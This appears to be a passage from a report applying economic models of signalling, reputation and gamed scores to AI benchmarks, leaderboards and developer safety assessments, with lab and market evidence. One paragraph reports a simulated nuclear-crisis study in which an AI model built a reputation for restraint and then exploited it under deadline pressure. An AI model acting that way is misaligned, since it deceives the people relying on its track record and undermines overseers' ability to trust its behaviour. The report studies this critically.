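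Frankel and Kartik's result applies to an audience that cares only about quality. They allow that it can reverse if the audience also cares enough about gaming ability. A customer might reasonably expect a developer who is good at tuning a model to a benchmark to be good at tuning one to the customer's needs. That argument is weaker for a risk assessment, because skill at making a model look safe does nothing to make it safe.

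Sellers who buy fake reviews may also be the ones who cut corners on their products. If quality and gaming ability are negatively related in this way, there can be several equilibria at the same stakes, each with a different weight on the score, so the stakes alone don't determine where gaming settles.

### Why the audience ends up trusting too much

The weight in the table is best for an audience that takes the senders' behaviour as given. Frankel and Kartik showed that an audience does better if it can commit in advance to a lower weight, because senders then game less. At stakes of 10, the best weight to commit to is about 0.16 rather than 0.2. This reduces the audience's average squared error only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.77, but senders also waste less effort.

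The commitment is hard to keep. Once senders have cut back on gaming, their scores are more reliable, and the best weight to put on them is 0.28. A single search engine with a large market share might be able to keep to a lower weight anyway. A bank in a competitive market can't, because it would lose business to banks that make full use of credit data. The market therefore settles at a weight of 0.2, with more gaming than the banks would jointly choose.

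An intermediary can partly commit on the audience's behalf. Ball (2019) studied a scorer who combines several features of a sender into one number. The most useful score gives some features less weight than their information justifies, so that senders have less reason to distort them, and gives others more weight to keep the score right on average. The audience is better off seeing only this score than all the underlying data, because it then can't undo the underweighting.

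### What the audience has to know

To discount scores correctly, the audience must know how much senders game on average and how much gaming ability varies among them. It can't learn either from the scores alone.

In the linear example, misjudging average gaming ability does limited damage. If the average is 2 but the audience believes it is 1, the audience overrates every sender by 0.5 at stakes of 2. At stakes of 30 it overrates them by only 0.3, because it gives the score so little weight. An error that is the same for everybody doesn't affect a ranking, but it can change a decision that depends on a fixed threshold.

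Getting the spread of gaming ability wrong is much worse. At stakes of 10, suppose the audience knows the average but thinks all senders are equally good at gaming. It subtracts 10 from each score and gives the result full weight. Its estimates are right on average, but their average squared error is 100. If it had ignored the scores and assumed every sender was average, the error would have been 1.

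An audience that adjusts its weight by comparing past scores with outcomes may never reach the equilibrium. Suppose the stakes are 10 and the audience starts with full trust. It finds that the best weight for the scores it has received is about 0.01 and switches to that weight, so senders nearly stop gaming. The next scores are nearly honest, so the best weight for them is 0.99, and when the audience switches back, the gaming returns. If both sides adjust fully each time, trust keeps swinging between 0.99 and 0.01 instead of settling at 0.2. An audience that moves only halfway to each new estimate gets within 0.01 of the equilibrium in three rounds.

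*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a similar problem in simulations. Periodically retraining a decision rule on new data, which the paper describes as the usual approach in industry, could converge slowly or not at all. The paper's alternative is to measure the cost of gaming directly and build it into the rule.

They tried this in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using a smartphone app that recorded how participants used their phones. Lenders in the region use similar data to decide who gets credit. To see how easily people could fake each habit, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants to change particular ones. Participants could manipulate outgoing calls and messages more easily than incoming ones, and the average length of their calls more easily than the variation in length. The researchers then offered people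 up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. When participants knew the rule, standard methods performed 23 per cent worse on average, while the rule that allowed for how hard each habit was to fake performed about 8 per cent worse.

Discounting can therefore work well even when senders know exactly how the audience will judge them. But the researchers had to pay people to game the system before they knew how much to discount. Leaderboard readers can't run that experiment on developers, and they rarely see how much tuning went into a score. Later, this report uses experiments and market data to help answer whether ordinary audiences discount by roughly the right amount without such information.

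## The case that trust breaks down

When an audience can adjust its estimate by any amount, as in the linear example above, trust declines gradually and never quite reaches zero. But many audiences have only a few options, such as a regulator deciding whether to approve a model or a company deciding whether to buy it. If a signal becomes slightly less trustworthy, they may keep the same decision or reverse it.

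### A central bank under pressure

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* illustrates this with a head of state who wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The firm can make a large investment (2), a small one (1) or none (0), and it thinks the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good economy, a large investment earns 1 and a small one earns 3/4. In a bad economy, a large investment loses 1 and a small one loses 1/4. The firm therefore makes the large investment if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the economy is good, and invests nothing if it is less than 25 per cent sure. Otherwise it makes the small investment, so without further information, when it is 50 per cent sure, it invests 1.

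The leader announces how the central bank will report on the economy, but sometimes secretly picks the message instead. The firm knows the bank's credibility (the chance that it reports as announced), but can't tell whether the leader interfered with a particular report.

If the bank is fully credible, the leader does best with a report that comes out "good" in three-quarters of good economies and a quarter of bad ones. After a "good" report, the firm is exactly 75 per cent sure the economy is good and makes the large investment. It still makes the small investment after a "bad" report, when it is 25 per cent sure. The two reports are equally common, so investment averages 3/2.

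Now suppose credibility is 2/3. A leader who can pick the message always picks "good", so under the same plan the firm would hear "good" in five-sixths of good economies and half of bad ones. On hearing it, the firm would be only 62.5 per cent sure that the economy is good, which is too little for the large investment. The leader can still get that investment by asking the bank for a completely accurate report. The firm then hears "good" in every good economy and, because of the interference, in a third of bad ones, so it is again 75 per cent sure. It invests 2 when it hears "good", which happens two-thirds of the time, and nothing otherwise, so the average investment is 4/3.

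Official reports stop influencing the firm when credibility falls just below 2/3. At a credibility of 0.66, even if the official report is completely accurate, a "good" message leaves the firm only 74.6 per cent sure that the message is true. No report can do better, so the firm makes the small investment whatever it hears, and the leader gets a payoff of 1. The leader would be willing to promise to interfere less, but the firm wouldn't believe it, because a leader who can choose the message will always choose "good".

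| Bank's credibility | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Someone who watched only investment would see no sign of trouble until credibility fell below 0.75, about eight percentage points above the point of collapse.

The threshold of 2/3 is one minus the tolerable lying rate. If the official report is accurate whenever the leader doesn't interfere, the firm hears a false "good" in a bad economy as often as the leader interferes. The firm's belief that the economy is good starts at 1/2 and needs to reach 3/4, the same numbers as Rayco, so it too can tolerate false good reports in a third of bad cases. The bank therefore has to resist interference in the other two-thirds. The earlier regulator, who wanted to be 99 per cent sure before approving a model,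 would need assessors who resist pressure in at least ten out of eleven unsafe cases.

The bank's resistance to pressure matters only when the economy is bad, because when it is good the leader has no reason to change the report. Suppose the bank always withstands pressure in a good economy but only half the time in a bad one. Its average credibility is 75 per cent, which is above the threshold, but it reports "good" in half of all bad economies, so the firm ignores it. A developer's safety team probably also faces the most pressure when its findings are bad, so its overall record of independence could be misleading.

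### When the audience gains from a weaker bank

The table also shows that the audience can do better when the bank is less credible. With a fully credible bank, the firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as without any report. When credibility is 2/3, it expects 1/3. The gain comes entirely from the bad reports, which now let the firm avoid losing money on a small investment in a bad economy. Rayco gains nothing at the same lying rate, because an applicant who admits to low ability gets the job that Rayco would have given her anyway.

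A fully trusted leader can blur bad news enough to keep the firm investing a little, but a less trusted leader has to let the bank report some bad news plainly, or the firm won't believe the good news. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* calls this productive mistrust and shows that it can arise in most settings where a fully credible sender would blur bad news.

The prosecutor in the earlier example has nothing of this kind to reveal, since the investigation clears only innocent defendants. If the prosecutor could sometimes tamper with the findings, the conviction rate would stay at 60 per cent until credibility fell to 4/7, and then drop to zero. Lower credibility would never make the judge better off. Approving or rejecting a model is also a yes-or-no decision, so a regulator probably shouldn't count on this benefit.

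### How common such collapses are

The paper proves that these collapses can occur in almost any conflict of interest where the sender cares only about what the audience does. The one exception is when the audience would give the sender its best result even if it knew the truth. Otherwise, for some initial belief and some level of credibility, a tiny loss of credibility causes a sudden drop in the sender's payoff. A particular audience may not be close to such a point.

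Trust rarely collapses as soon as credibility falls below full, because an audience that acts when it is 75 or 99 per cent sure can tolerate some interference. Only an audience that insists on certainty about some fact would react to the slightest doubt. But a small loss of credibility can still be enough to cause a collapse. If the regulator wanted to be 99.9 per cent sure, its assessors would have to resist pressure in 99.1 per cent of unsafe cases.

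These results assume that the parties settle on the equilibrium the sender likes best. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, dropped that assumption and found that, for almost all audience preferences, a nearly credible sender does nearly as well as a fully credible one in every equilibrium. A procedure that almost always binds the sender therefore prevents babbling, whereas repeated dealings alone may not.

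The model compares banks of different credibility and doesn't follow one bank over time, but it suggests how a modest scandal could have a large effect. If news of interference lowered the firm's estimate of the bank's credibility from 70 to 65 per cent, and the leader adjusted the official report as well as possible, average investment would fall from 1.4 to 1.

An audience that sees many reports has some protection against false ones. In *Credible Persuasion* (2022), the audience can't check individual messages but sees how often the sender uses each one. If the firm knows that half of all economies are good and expects accurate reports, it should hear "good" half the time. If the leader also reported some bad economies as good, the firm would hear "good" more than half the time. But few AI developers publish enough risk assessments for such a count to mean much, and nobody knows what share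 of them should be reassuring.

### A record of true results that teaches nothing

A signal can also fail abruptly even when every report is true. *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2026) studies a sender who gets two independent test results in each period and must publish exactly one. The sender is either good or bad, and the audience wants to find out which.

Suppose each of the two results is right 70 per cent of the time. A good sender has to publish a favourable result whenever both are favourable, which happens in 49 per cent of periods. A bad sender can publish a favourable result unless both are unfavourable, so it can do this in up to 51 per cent of periods. Both types of sender can therefore publish favourable results exactly half the time, and if they do, the audience learns nothing from even an endless record. If each result is right 72 per cent of the time,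 a good sender publishes favourable results at least 52 per cent of the time and a bad one at most 48 per cent. The audience then eventually learns the truth, whatever the senders do. The boundary between the two cases is an accuracy of 1/√2, or about 70.7 per cent.

In one of Bird and Frug's equilibria, a sender publishes favourable results whenever it can until the audience accepts it, and only then switches to the uninformative mixture. A good sender is willing to switch because the audience no longer reads anything into new results, so it loses nothing by publishing an unfavourable one. For many initial beliefs, senders can get accepted almost as often as the prosecutor's method would allow.

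The boundary rises if the sender has more results to choose from. By the same calculation, a sender who publishes one result out of ten can keep the audience uninformed even if each result is right 93 per cent of the time. This assumes independent errors, but repeated runs of one benchmark may share the same flaws.

### Strong results before a collapse

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models an ongoing relationship between an investor and a startup that knows whether its business is viable. The investor funds the startup but sees only a noisy measure of its performance, such as growth in subscribers. A viable startup grows at a steady average rate, while an unviable one has no growth on average unless it secretly pays to boost its numbers, for example with special promotions. At random moments the investor gets a chance to pull out for good. The investor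 wants to stay only if the startup is viable, while the startup wants the funding to continue.

In equilibrium, the investor pulls out at the first opportunity once its suspicion has passed a cut-off. An unviable startup that cares little about the future never boosts its numbers, because the benefit isn't worth the effort. A more patient one doesn't boost while its reputation is good and the funding is safe. As suspicion approaches the cut-off, it boosts more and more. Beyond the cut-off it soon stops boosting, since the investor will probably leave before the startup can recover.

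The next table shows an example that uses the paper's parameter values, with a year as the unit of time. The investor gets an average of two chances a year to pull out. Funding is worth 1 a year to an unviable startup, which saves another 1 a year if it doesn't boost at all. Both sides discount the future at a rate of 50 per cent a year. The table gives growth as a share of a viable startup's average.

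| Investor's belief that the startup is unviable | Average growth if it is unviable | Average growth the investor expects |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 80% |
| 35% | 31% | 76% |
| 50% | 63% | 82% |
| 56.5% (cut-off) | 83% | 91% |
| 65% | 0% | 35% |

Expected growth first falls as suspicion rises, because the startup is more likely to be unviable. It then climbs, because unviable startups work so hard to boost it, and peaks at the level of suspicion where the investor leaves. The investor allows for this boosting. But at the cut-off, the difference in growth between viable and unviable startups is only a sixth of what it would be without boosting, so high growth is weak evidence of viability when the investor most needs to tell the two apart.

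Ekmekci and colleagues see this pattern in some famous corporate failures. The Chinese coffee chain Luckin reported that it had sold 470 per cent more items in the third quarter of 2019 than a year earlier. In April 2020 it admitted to fabricating sales data, and its share price fell by 75 per cent. The blood-testing company Theranos claimed revenue of $100 million in 2014, about a thousand times the real figure. These cases fit the model, but we know about them because they ended in collapse. To tell whether a spike is a useful warning, we would also need to know how many sound companies had similar spikes.

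### How better measurement can reduce learning

A less noisy measure of growth makes any given difference between startups easier to see, but it also gives an unviable startup more reason to hide the difference. Whether the investor does better as a result depends on how quickly they can act.

When there is almost no noise, an unviable startup that doesn't boost is exposed immediately, but it keeps receiving 2 a year (1 from the funding and 1 in saved costs) until the investor's next chance to leave. With two chances a year, that is worth as much as a permanent income of 0.4 a year, while boosting all the time would bring in 1 a year. So the startup boosts almost fully, and the investor does no better than with no information. A measure that is pure noise is useless too, so this investor does best with an intermediate amount of noise.

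If the investor got a chance to leave less than once every two years on average, an unviable startup would prefer to be exposed, and the investor would learn the truth almost at once. Suppose the investor initially thinks the startup is equally likely to be viable or unviable, gains 1 by leaving an unviable startup and loses 1 by leaving a viable one. The investor's expected payoff is about 0.22 with a chance to leave every two and a half years, but close to zero with a chance every six months. Fewer chances to leave help the investor because they give an unviable startup less reason to hide that it is unviable.

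In this model, transparency means less random error in the result, and the investor never sees the boosting itself. Collecting more votes on a leaderboard is the same kind of transparency, since it makes a score more precise without showing how the developer achieved it. Nothing in the model suggests that revealing the gaming would backfire.

### Why patience can work against honesty

Ekmekci and colleagues found that as the startup becomes very patient, it boosts almost fully whenever its funding is at stake, and the investor learns nothing useful. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier condition for honesty, under which senders who care more about the future are harder to tempt. The result still holds if the investor becomes patient at a comparable rate. The investor learns nearly everything only if it becomes far more patient than the startup, because it can then wait. Ekmekci and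 Maestri (2019), in *Reputation and Screening in a Noisy Environment with Irreversible Actions*, had already obtained a similar result in a model with separate periods.

The two claims are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the audience sees. In Sobel's model, the audience finds out after each message whether it was true, so a patient sender has to protect a record of accuracy. In the startup model, the investor sees only growth, so a patient startup protects its growth record instead. In one version of that model the truth does come out, but the relationship ends at that point, so the startup has no future trust to protect. Reputation-building also helps Sobel's audience, which gets good advice in the meantime, whereas the boosted growth is worthless to the investor.

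*Marginal Reputation* (2024) gives conditions under which a patient sender can do as well as if it had bound itself to a reporting rule, even if the audience never learns what the sender knew. In one application, lying must leave the sender slightly worse off. The rule the sender would choose may still be selective, like the prosecutor's, so the result doesn't guarantee honesty.

Honesty also costs an unviable startup more than it costs a seller with a bad item. A seller who admits that today's item is bad loses one sale, and tomorrow's item may be good. The startup stays unviable, so honest numbers cost it all its future funding, while boosting them costs a limited amount each year. The more the startup cares about the future, the more attractive boosting becomes. In the case with almost no noise and two chances a year to leave, boosting would have to cost more than 4 a year, four times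 what the funding is worth, before the startup accepted exposure. If its discount rate were half as high, the threshold would be 8.

A developer's benchmark scores are closer to the seller's case, since customers soon find out how good a model is and the next one may be better. A developer whose whole approach to safety is inadequate looks more like the unviable startup. Its problem persists from one model to the next, the public may not discover it for years, and the developer could lose the right to release anything after an honest assessment.

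The outcome also depends on what the audience can do. Best and Quigley's customers come back after punishing a seller, but the investor leaves permanently and can't credibly promise to stay if the numbers are bad. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest the investor might learn more if it could commit to a grace period, tie the amount of funding to performance, or rely on very large fines for manipulation.

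When people leave, they can also lose the evidence that would restore their trust. *The Confidence Game* (2026) describes a 2003 model by Ely and Välimäki in which customers learn about a mechanic only by hiring him. His desire to look good can distort his advice so much that they stop hiring him, and then he can't show them that he is honest.

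## When the sender does not pay for lost trust

The honesty limit of 4.5 is based only on the sender's own expected loss, with trust worth 1 per period, a discount factor of 0.9 and an even chance of detection. Other people may lose far more when an audience stops believing a signal, and a selfish sender has no reason to consider their losses.

The three accounts of gaming differ mainly on how much of the loss the sender bears when people stop trusting its signal. Reputation can keep a sender honest if it bears the whole loss, but a sender that bears only a small part will game the signal more than everyone who depends on it would want. The result then depends on whether the audience can discount the signal or has to accept or reject it outright.

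### One signal, many senders

Suppose five developers share a leaderboard, and its readers' trust is worth 1 per period to the five together, or 0.2 each. If readers catch one developer gaming the leaderboard, they stop trusting all of it. The expected loss is still 4.5, but the developer responsible bears only 0.9 of it and the other four bear 3.6. A trick that gains 1 therefore leaves that developer 0.1 better off, though it would leave a developer that bore the whole loss 3.5 worse off.

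All five developers can make the same calculation. If they all use the trick, and readers have a 50% chance of catching each of them, the leaderboard survives only one time in 32. Each developer gains 1 but loses an average of 1.74, so all five would do better by staying honest.

A developer that expects its rivals to game the leaderboard has little to lose by gaming it too. If the other four are using the trick, the leaderboard will probably collapse anyway, and the fifth developer's limit falls from 0.9 to about 0.06. It might turn down a gain of 0.5 while it trusts its rivals but take it once it stops trusting them. Gaming can therefore spread quickly on a shared signal, even if the gains from it haven't changed. Review sites face a similar problem with sellers who buy fake reviews, because all the sellers depend on the same readers' trust.

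Economists study this problem as collective reputation. According to the literature review in *A Gate-and-Menu Theory of Collective Tourism Brand Value* (2026), when customers can't tell a group's members apart, the members choose lower quality than would be best for the group and so erode their shared reputation. The review also describes a 1996 model by Jean Tirole in which a group's reputation can settle at different levels depending on its history.

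Sharing a signal can also make gaming harder to notice. If readers judge a leaderboard only by how well its rankings match their experience overall, they may overlook one inflated score. If the chance of detection drops from 0.5 to 0.1, each developer's limit falls from 0.9 to 0.18.

The developers are also unlikely to benefit equally from the leaderboard. One that gets half of its value has a limit of 2.25, while one that gets a fiftieth has a limit of 0.09. A developer whose models rank badly might even be glad if readers stopped trusting the leaderboard.

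Pooling does have advantages. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2023) models markets such as franchising, where a central owner and its local partners jointly determine quality. Combining the signals from all local markets gives customers better information about the owner, which strengthens its incentive to maintain quality, but it also encourages the local partners to free-ride. By analogy, a leaderboard's shared name may do more to keep its operator careful than to keep the developers honest. In the two-firm model of *The benefit of collective reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2019), a shared brand encourages free-riding in the long run, but in the short run it weakens the temptation to exploit a good reputation.

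### Cashing in when the stakes rise

A sender with a limit of 4.5 tells the truth whenever a lie would gain 1. If a matter then comes up on which a lie would gain 10, the sender lies and expects to come out 5.5 ahead. Receivers could not have foreseen this from its record, because on small matters it behaved exactly like a sender that would never lie.

A sender that expects a chance to tell a big lie is more honest until then, because it will need the audience's trust for that lie to work. If it can see the chance five periods ahead, its limit for smaller lies rises from 4.5 to about 6.1.

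In the earlier two-period version of Sobel's game, where the audience is 50 per cent sure that it is dealing with a friend, an enemy lies less in the first period when more is at stake in the second. The enemy lies in the first period 68 per cent of the time if both periods are equally important, but 25 per cent of the time if the second is ten times as important.

The audience therefore gets better information in the first period but learns less about the sender. A true first message now raises the audience's confidence that the sender is a friend from 50 to only 57 per cent, compared with 76 per cent before. In the second period, when ten times as much is at stake, every enemy lies.

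Spies face a similar question of timing. In *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024), a spy who can secretly observe an opponent's messages reveals this by acting on them. The spy therefore tends to hold back at first, and the opponent grows less careful. The paper quotes the tennis player Andre Agassi, who had learned to read a rival's serve. He avoided using this knowledge for most of the match, saving it for a point where it could give him a decisive advantage.

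An audience can protect itself by trusting the sender only when the sender has little to gain from lying. If it ignores what the sender says when the stakes are high, the sender has no reason to lie then. But this requires the audience to know how much the sender stands to gain. A leaderboard's readers, for example, may not realise that a routine-looking score will decide whether a developer wins a large contract.

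People don't always exploit their credibility when they could. In an experiment reported in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders with private information advised followers on a joint investment that often benefited the leader more. Leaders passed up advice that might have profited them in order to protect their credibility.

A sender may also give up its reputation because trust has become less valuable. In *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022) studied an agent that can keep up costly good behaviour or abandon it permanently. The benefit of continuing rises and falls at random. A strong agent always continues, while a weak one continues only if it gains from doing so. They suggest that oil companies that fund environmental projects to look responsible will tend to cut them when oil prices are unusually low.

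With the values from one of their examples, the benefit depends on a quantity that averages 1. Suppose the market thinks an agent is 30 per cent likely to be strong. A weak agent then always carries on while the quantity stays above about 0.41. If it falls to 0.2, a weak agent gives up 73 per cent of the time, so the market raises its estimate for an agent that carries on to 61 per cent. Carrying on after that doesn't improve the agent's reputation until the quantity falls below 0.2.

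For the same reason, a developer's honesty on routine matters is weak evidence of how it would behave under pressure. Publishing a bad result just before a funding round would be much better evidence.

### Relationships that start small

Two parties who don't fully trust each other can start with small stakes and raise them gradually, so that cheating now always puts something larger at risk. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, calculated how fast the stakes should grow. In their model, the audience has a hidden motive. For example, a manufacturer who knows the state of demand recommends a retail price to a retailer, who may secretly prefer a different one. If the retailer ever acts on that preference, the manufacturer stops giving it useful information.

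The truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the manufacturer wants the retailer to choose the matching number. A biased retailer wants a number that is higher by *b*. Each side loses the square of the distance from its preferred number, multiplied by the stakes in that period. A biased retailer that follows the recommendation therefore loses *b*² times today's stakes. If it follows its own preference instead, it will have to guess in the next period, which costs it 1/4 times tomorrow's stakes. The two losses are equal if

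tomorrow's stakes = 4*b*² × today's stakes.

The same growth rate applies in longer relationships. With a bias of 1, the stakes quadruple every period, so over ten periods the first accounts for about three-millionths of the total stakes and the last for 75 per cent. With a bias of 2, the stakes grow sixteenfold every period. With a bias below 1/2, they shrink.

Suppose the bias is 1 and 90 of 100 retailers are biased. In the manufacturer's best equilibrium, all 90 behave perfectly for the first six periods, and 80 of them reveal their bias over the next three. That leaves ten biased and ten unbiased retailers with spotless records going into the period that carries three-quarters of the stakes, when the ten biased ones act on their bias.

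Starting small removes most of the bad partners while little is at stake, but a partner with a perfect record at the end still has only an even chance of behaving well. The manufacturer accepts this because it does better by telling the truth as long as the risk of betrayal is at most 1/(2*b*), which is 50 per cent here.

Starting small can also work against other kinds of hidden motive. Atakan and colleagues mention two examples. Sobel's 1985 paper includes a loan model that starts small, and in Joel Watson's work, cooperative partners can build lasting cooperation this way even though some partners would rather betray each other.

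### When the end is near

A sender's discount factor can also reflect the chance that the relationship will continue. If a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 sees a 44 per cent chance of going out of business before its next release, its effective discount factor falls to about 0.5, where the honesty limit is only 0.5. Employees can have even shorter horizons than their employer, for example if they plan to leave after a launch.

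In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) worked through a five-period case. A board can appoint a safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it per period, or an abler one, who is worth 1 if he follows the policy it likes and 0 if he doesn't. The board sees only a one-in-three chance that the abler candidate shares its views, so for a single period it would choose the safe one.

With five periods ahead, the board starts with the abler candidate because, even if he disagrees with it, he will follow its policy for the first three periods to protect his position. He follows it only half the time in the fourth period and never in the fifth. The board still gains, since it gets several good periods from someone it would not otherwise have appointed.

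*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found a similar pattern when it placed AI models in simulated nuclear crises. In open-ended games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 consistently signalled restraint and acted accordingly. Under deadline pressure, it exploited the reputation this had earned it. A war game is very different from a report on a coding task, but the result suggests that good behaviour in an open-ended test may not carry over to a situation with a deadline.

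### Harm to people outside the audience

In the cases so far, the people who rely on a signal are also the ones harmed if it is wrong. But a false risk assessment can hurt people who never bought the product and had no say in its release.

Suppose that nine models in ten are safe. Customers gain 1 from using a safe model and lose 3 from using an unsafe one, so they want to be at least 75 per cent sure that a model is safe before they use it. Outsiders also gain 1 if customers use a safe model but lose 99 if they use an unsafe one, so they would want to be at least 99 per cent sure. Like the earlier regulator with the same standard, outsiders can tolerate reports that call at most one in eleven unsafe models safe. Customers are already 90 per cent sure before they read any report, so they will use the model even if the report always says "safe".

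The table gives the totals for 1,000 models, of which 900 are safe, if customers use every model that the report calls safe.

| How often the report calls an unsafe model safe | Customers' total | Outsiders' total |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 900 | 900 |
| One time in eleven | 873 | 0 |
| Always | 600 | −9,000 |

Customers would prefer an honest report, but they still gain 600 by using the model when the report is worthless, and they gain nothing if they use no models. The developer could therefore lose all its credibility without losing a sale. Its honesty limit is zero even if customers detect every lie, because they have no reason to act on what they find. They could boycott the developer to punish it, but they would give up the 600 themselves.

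Outsiders may stop believing the report long before customers do, but their distrust doesn't affect the developer unless they can influence the decision. A regulator can take outsiders' losses into account by refusing to approve any model that is less than 99 per cent likely to be safe. If it applied the customers' standard of 75 per cent, it would approve every model.

### False alarms and false reassurance

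A sender can also gain by overstating a danger. Whether it does depends on how it would pay for each kind of mistake. If a false alarm costs an assessor *A* and a missed disaster costs it *B*, the assessor does best to warn whenever it thinks the chance of disaster is above

*A* / (*A* + *B*).

The outsiders in the last example lose 1 from a false alarm and 99 from a missed disaster, so they would want a warning whenever the risk is above 1 per cent. An assessor that loses 1 from a false alarm and only 3 from a missed disaster doesn't warn until the risk reaches 25 per cent. If it instead loses 999 from a missed disaster, because the public would never forgive it, it warns at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

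A developer that sells the model it is assessing has a reason to understate the danger, because a warning reduces its sales and others would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. A public agency may have a reason to overstate the danger if it takes the blame for disasters but doesn't pay for unnecessary precautions. A developer might also benefit from calling its model dangerously capable, if customers care more about the capability than the danger.

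The two kinds of exaggeration produce very different track records. Suppose the chance of disaster is one in fifty each time, and two assessors report without doing any work, one always warning and the other always saying "safe". After ten reports, there is an 82 per cent chance that no disaster has happened. If none has, the first assessor has been wrong every time and the second right every time, although their reports are equally uninformative.

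Outsiders would still do better to follow the assessor who always warns. They would lose an average of 0.98 per report to unnecessary precautions, compared with 1.98 to false reassurance. An audience that only counts mistakes will therefore trust the wrong assessor. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if people take precautions and prevent the disaster.

A rare disaster can reverse these reputations suddenly. Suppose an audience thinks an assessor is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful assessor's warnings come true one time in ten, and a careless one's come true one time in fifty. After ten false alarms, an audience that looks only at how warnings turn out would still be 30 per cent sure that the assessor was careful. Now suppose that a careful assessor misses one disaster in ten, while a careless one misses them all. A single missed disaster would cut the audience's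 confidence from 50 to 9 per cent, about as much as 27 false alarms would, but the audience may lose confidence too late to prevent the harm.

False alarms can also make true warnings useless. *Marginal Reputation* points out that a request for something the sender wants anyway is persuasive only if the audience believes the sender tends to ask when complying is in the audience's interest. If the risk is one in fifty, customers who want to be 75 per cent sure of safety will act on a warning only if the assessor raises false alarms in no more than about 6 per cent of safe cases. Outsiders, whom a disaster would hurt most, would want precautions even if the assessor warned every time, so they could accept warnings that are too frequent for customers to act on.

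### What it takes to make the sender pay

If readers can tell which developer gamed a leaderboard, they can stop trusting that developer and go on trusting the others. The other four then no longer lose a combined 3.6 because of a rival's gaming. But the developer that gamed the leaderboard still loses only 0.9, so a trick that gains 1 remains worthwhile.

Expulsion may work better. *The Economics of Collective Brands* finds that if a group can monitor its members perfectly and expel any that don't invest in quality, each member has a stronger incentive to invest than a firm on its own would have, because a good collective reputation is worth more than an individual one. The incentive grows with the size of the group. To use this remedy, a leaderboard's operators would need to detect gaming reliably and be willing to remove even the best-known developers.

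Liability makes the sender pay directly for other people's losses. The fine for detected gaming would have to be 7.2, the amount the other four developers lose when the leaderboard collapses, for one of the five to face the full expected loss of 4.5. Deterring the single lie that gains 10 would take a fine of more than 11. Kartik's model suggests that even with a fine that grows with the size of the lie, only the weaker senders will make claims that tell them apart, while the strongest will still all make the same claim.

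Somebody also has to prove the misstatement, and the sender must be able to pay. Suppose an unsafe model would cause 99 in damage, a safe one would earn its developer 1, and the developer has only 20 in assets. The most it can lose is 20, so it would release a model if it were just over 95 per cent sure the model was safe. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would want to be 99 per cent sure.

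Another remedy is to divide a large decision into smaller stages. If lying about the whole decision would gain the sender 10, splitting it into five stages worth 2 each would keep the gain from any one lie below the limit of 4.5. The audience must learn the truth about each stage before the next one begins, or the sender can lie in all five and gain the full 10.

Atakan and colleagues found that spreading the stakes over more periods benefits the sender without making the other side worse off, but they didn't include losses from delay. Some decisions also can't be divided. A developer can offer a model to a hundred users before offering it to a million, but it can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

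Outside checks raise the chance of detection but may not be enough on their own. Even certain detection raises the limit only from 4.5 to 9, so a lie that gains 10 would still be profitable. For one of the five developers on the leaderboard, the limit rises from 0.9 to 1.8.

Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, modelled a sender whose actions stay hidden unless someone inspects them. In this model, a temporary punishment for deception can lead to the same inspection policy as permanently ending the relationship.

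Somebody must also have a reason to carry out the checks. An audience that is certain a sender is honest won't pay to inspect it, and once the inspections stop, the sender can start lying again. The customers in the earlier example would use the model even after a bad result. To protect outsiders, an inspector would have to report to someone who takes their losses into account and can stop the release.

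## Evidence from experiments, online reviews and credit ratings

Much of the theory assumes that audiences know roughly how far to discount a gamed signal, and that senders game less when they have more to lose. Both assumptions may be wrong about real people, and economists have tested them in laboratories, the stock market and online reviews, where they can compare what senders said with the truth, or at least with a more trustworthy source.

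### Too honest and too trusting

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, turned Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model into a game for students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender saw the number and sent a message about it to the receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by a fixed bias, which both players knew. No two players played together more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

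The table compares the correlations in the experiment with those in the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias | Truth and message: theory | Truth and message: observed | Message and choice: theory | Message and choice: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

As the theory predicts, senders revealed less and receivers trusted less as the bias grew. But with a bias of 4, where only babbling is possible in theory, senders still revealed quite a lot and receivers still listened.

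With a bias of 4, receivers earned an average of 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they could have averaged by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Yet the messages contained information they could have used. When senders said "5", the true number averaged 3.25, and a receiver who responded by choosing 3 would have averaged about 80 points. Taking the message literally would have earned about 70, and subtracting the whole bias of 4, as some receivers did, would have earned about 69. Receivers therefore needed to discount the messages, but by less than the sender's full bias, and many got the amount wrong.

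In one session the students played 31 rounds and learned the true number after each, but they did not clearly move towards the equilibrium. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes a similar pattern across 25 years of experiments. Senders tend simply to add something to the truth, so receivers can infer more than they could in equilibrium. The paper calls this behaviour strategically unstable.

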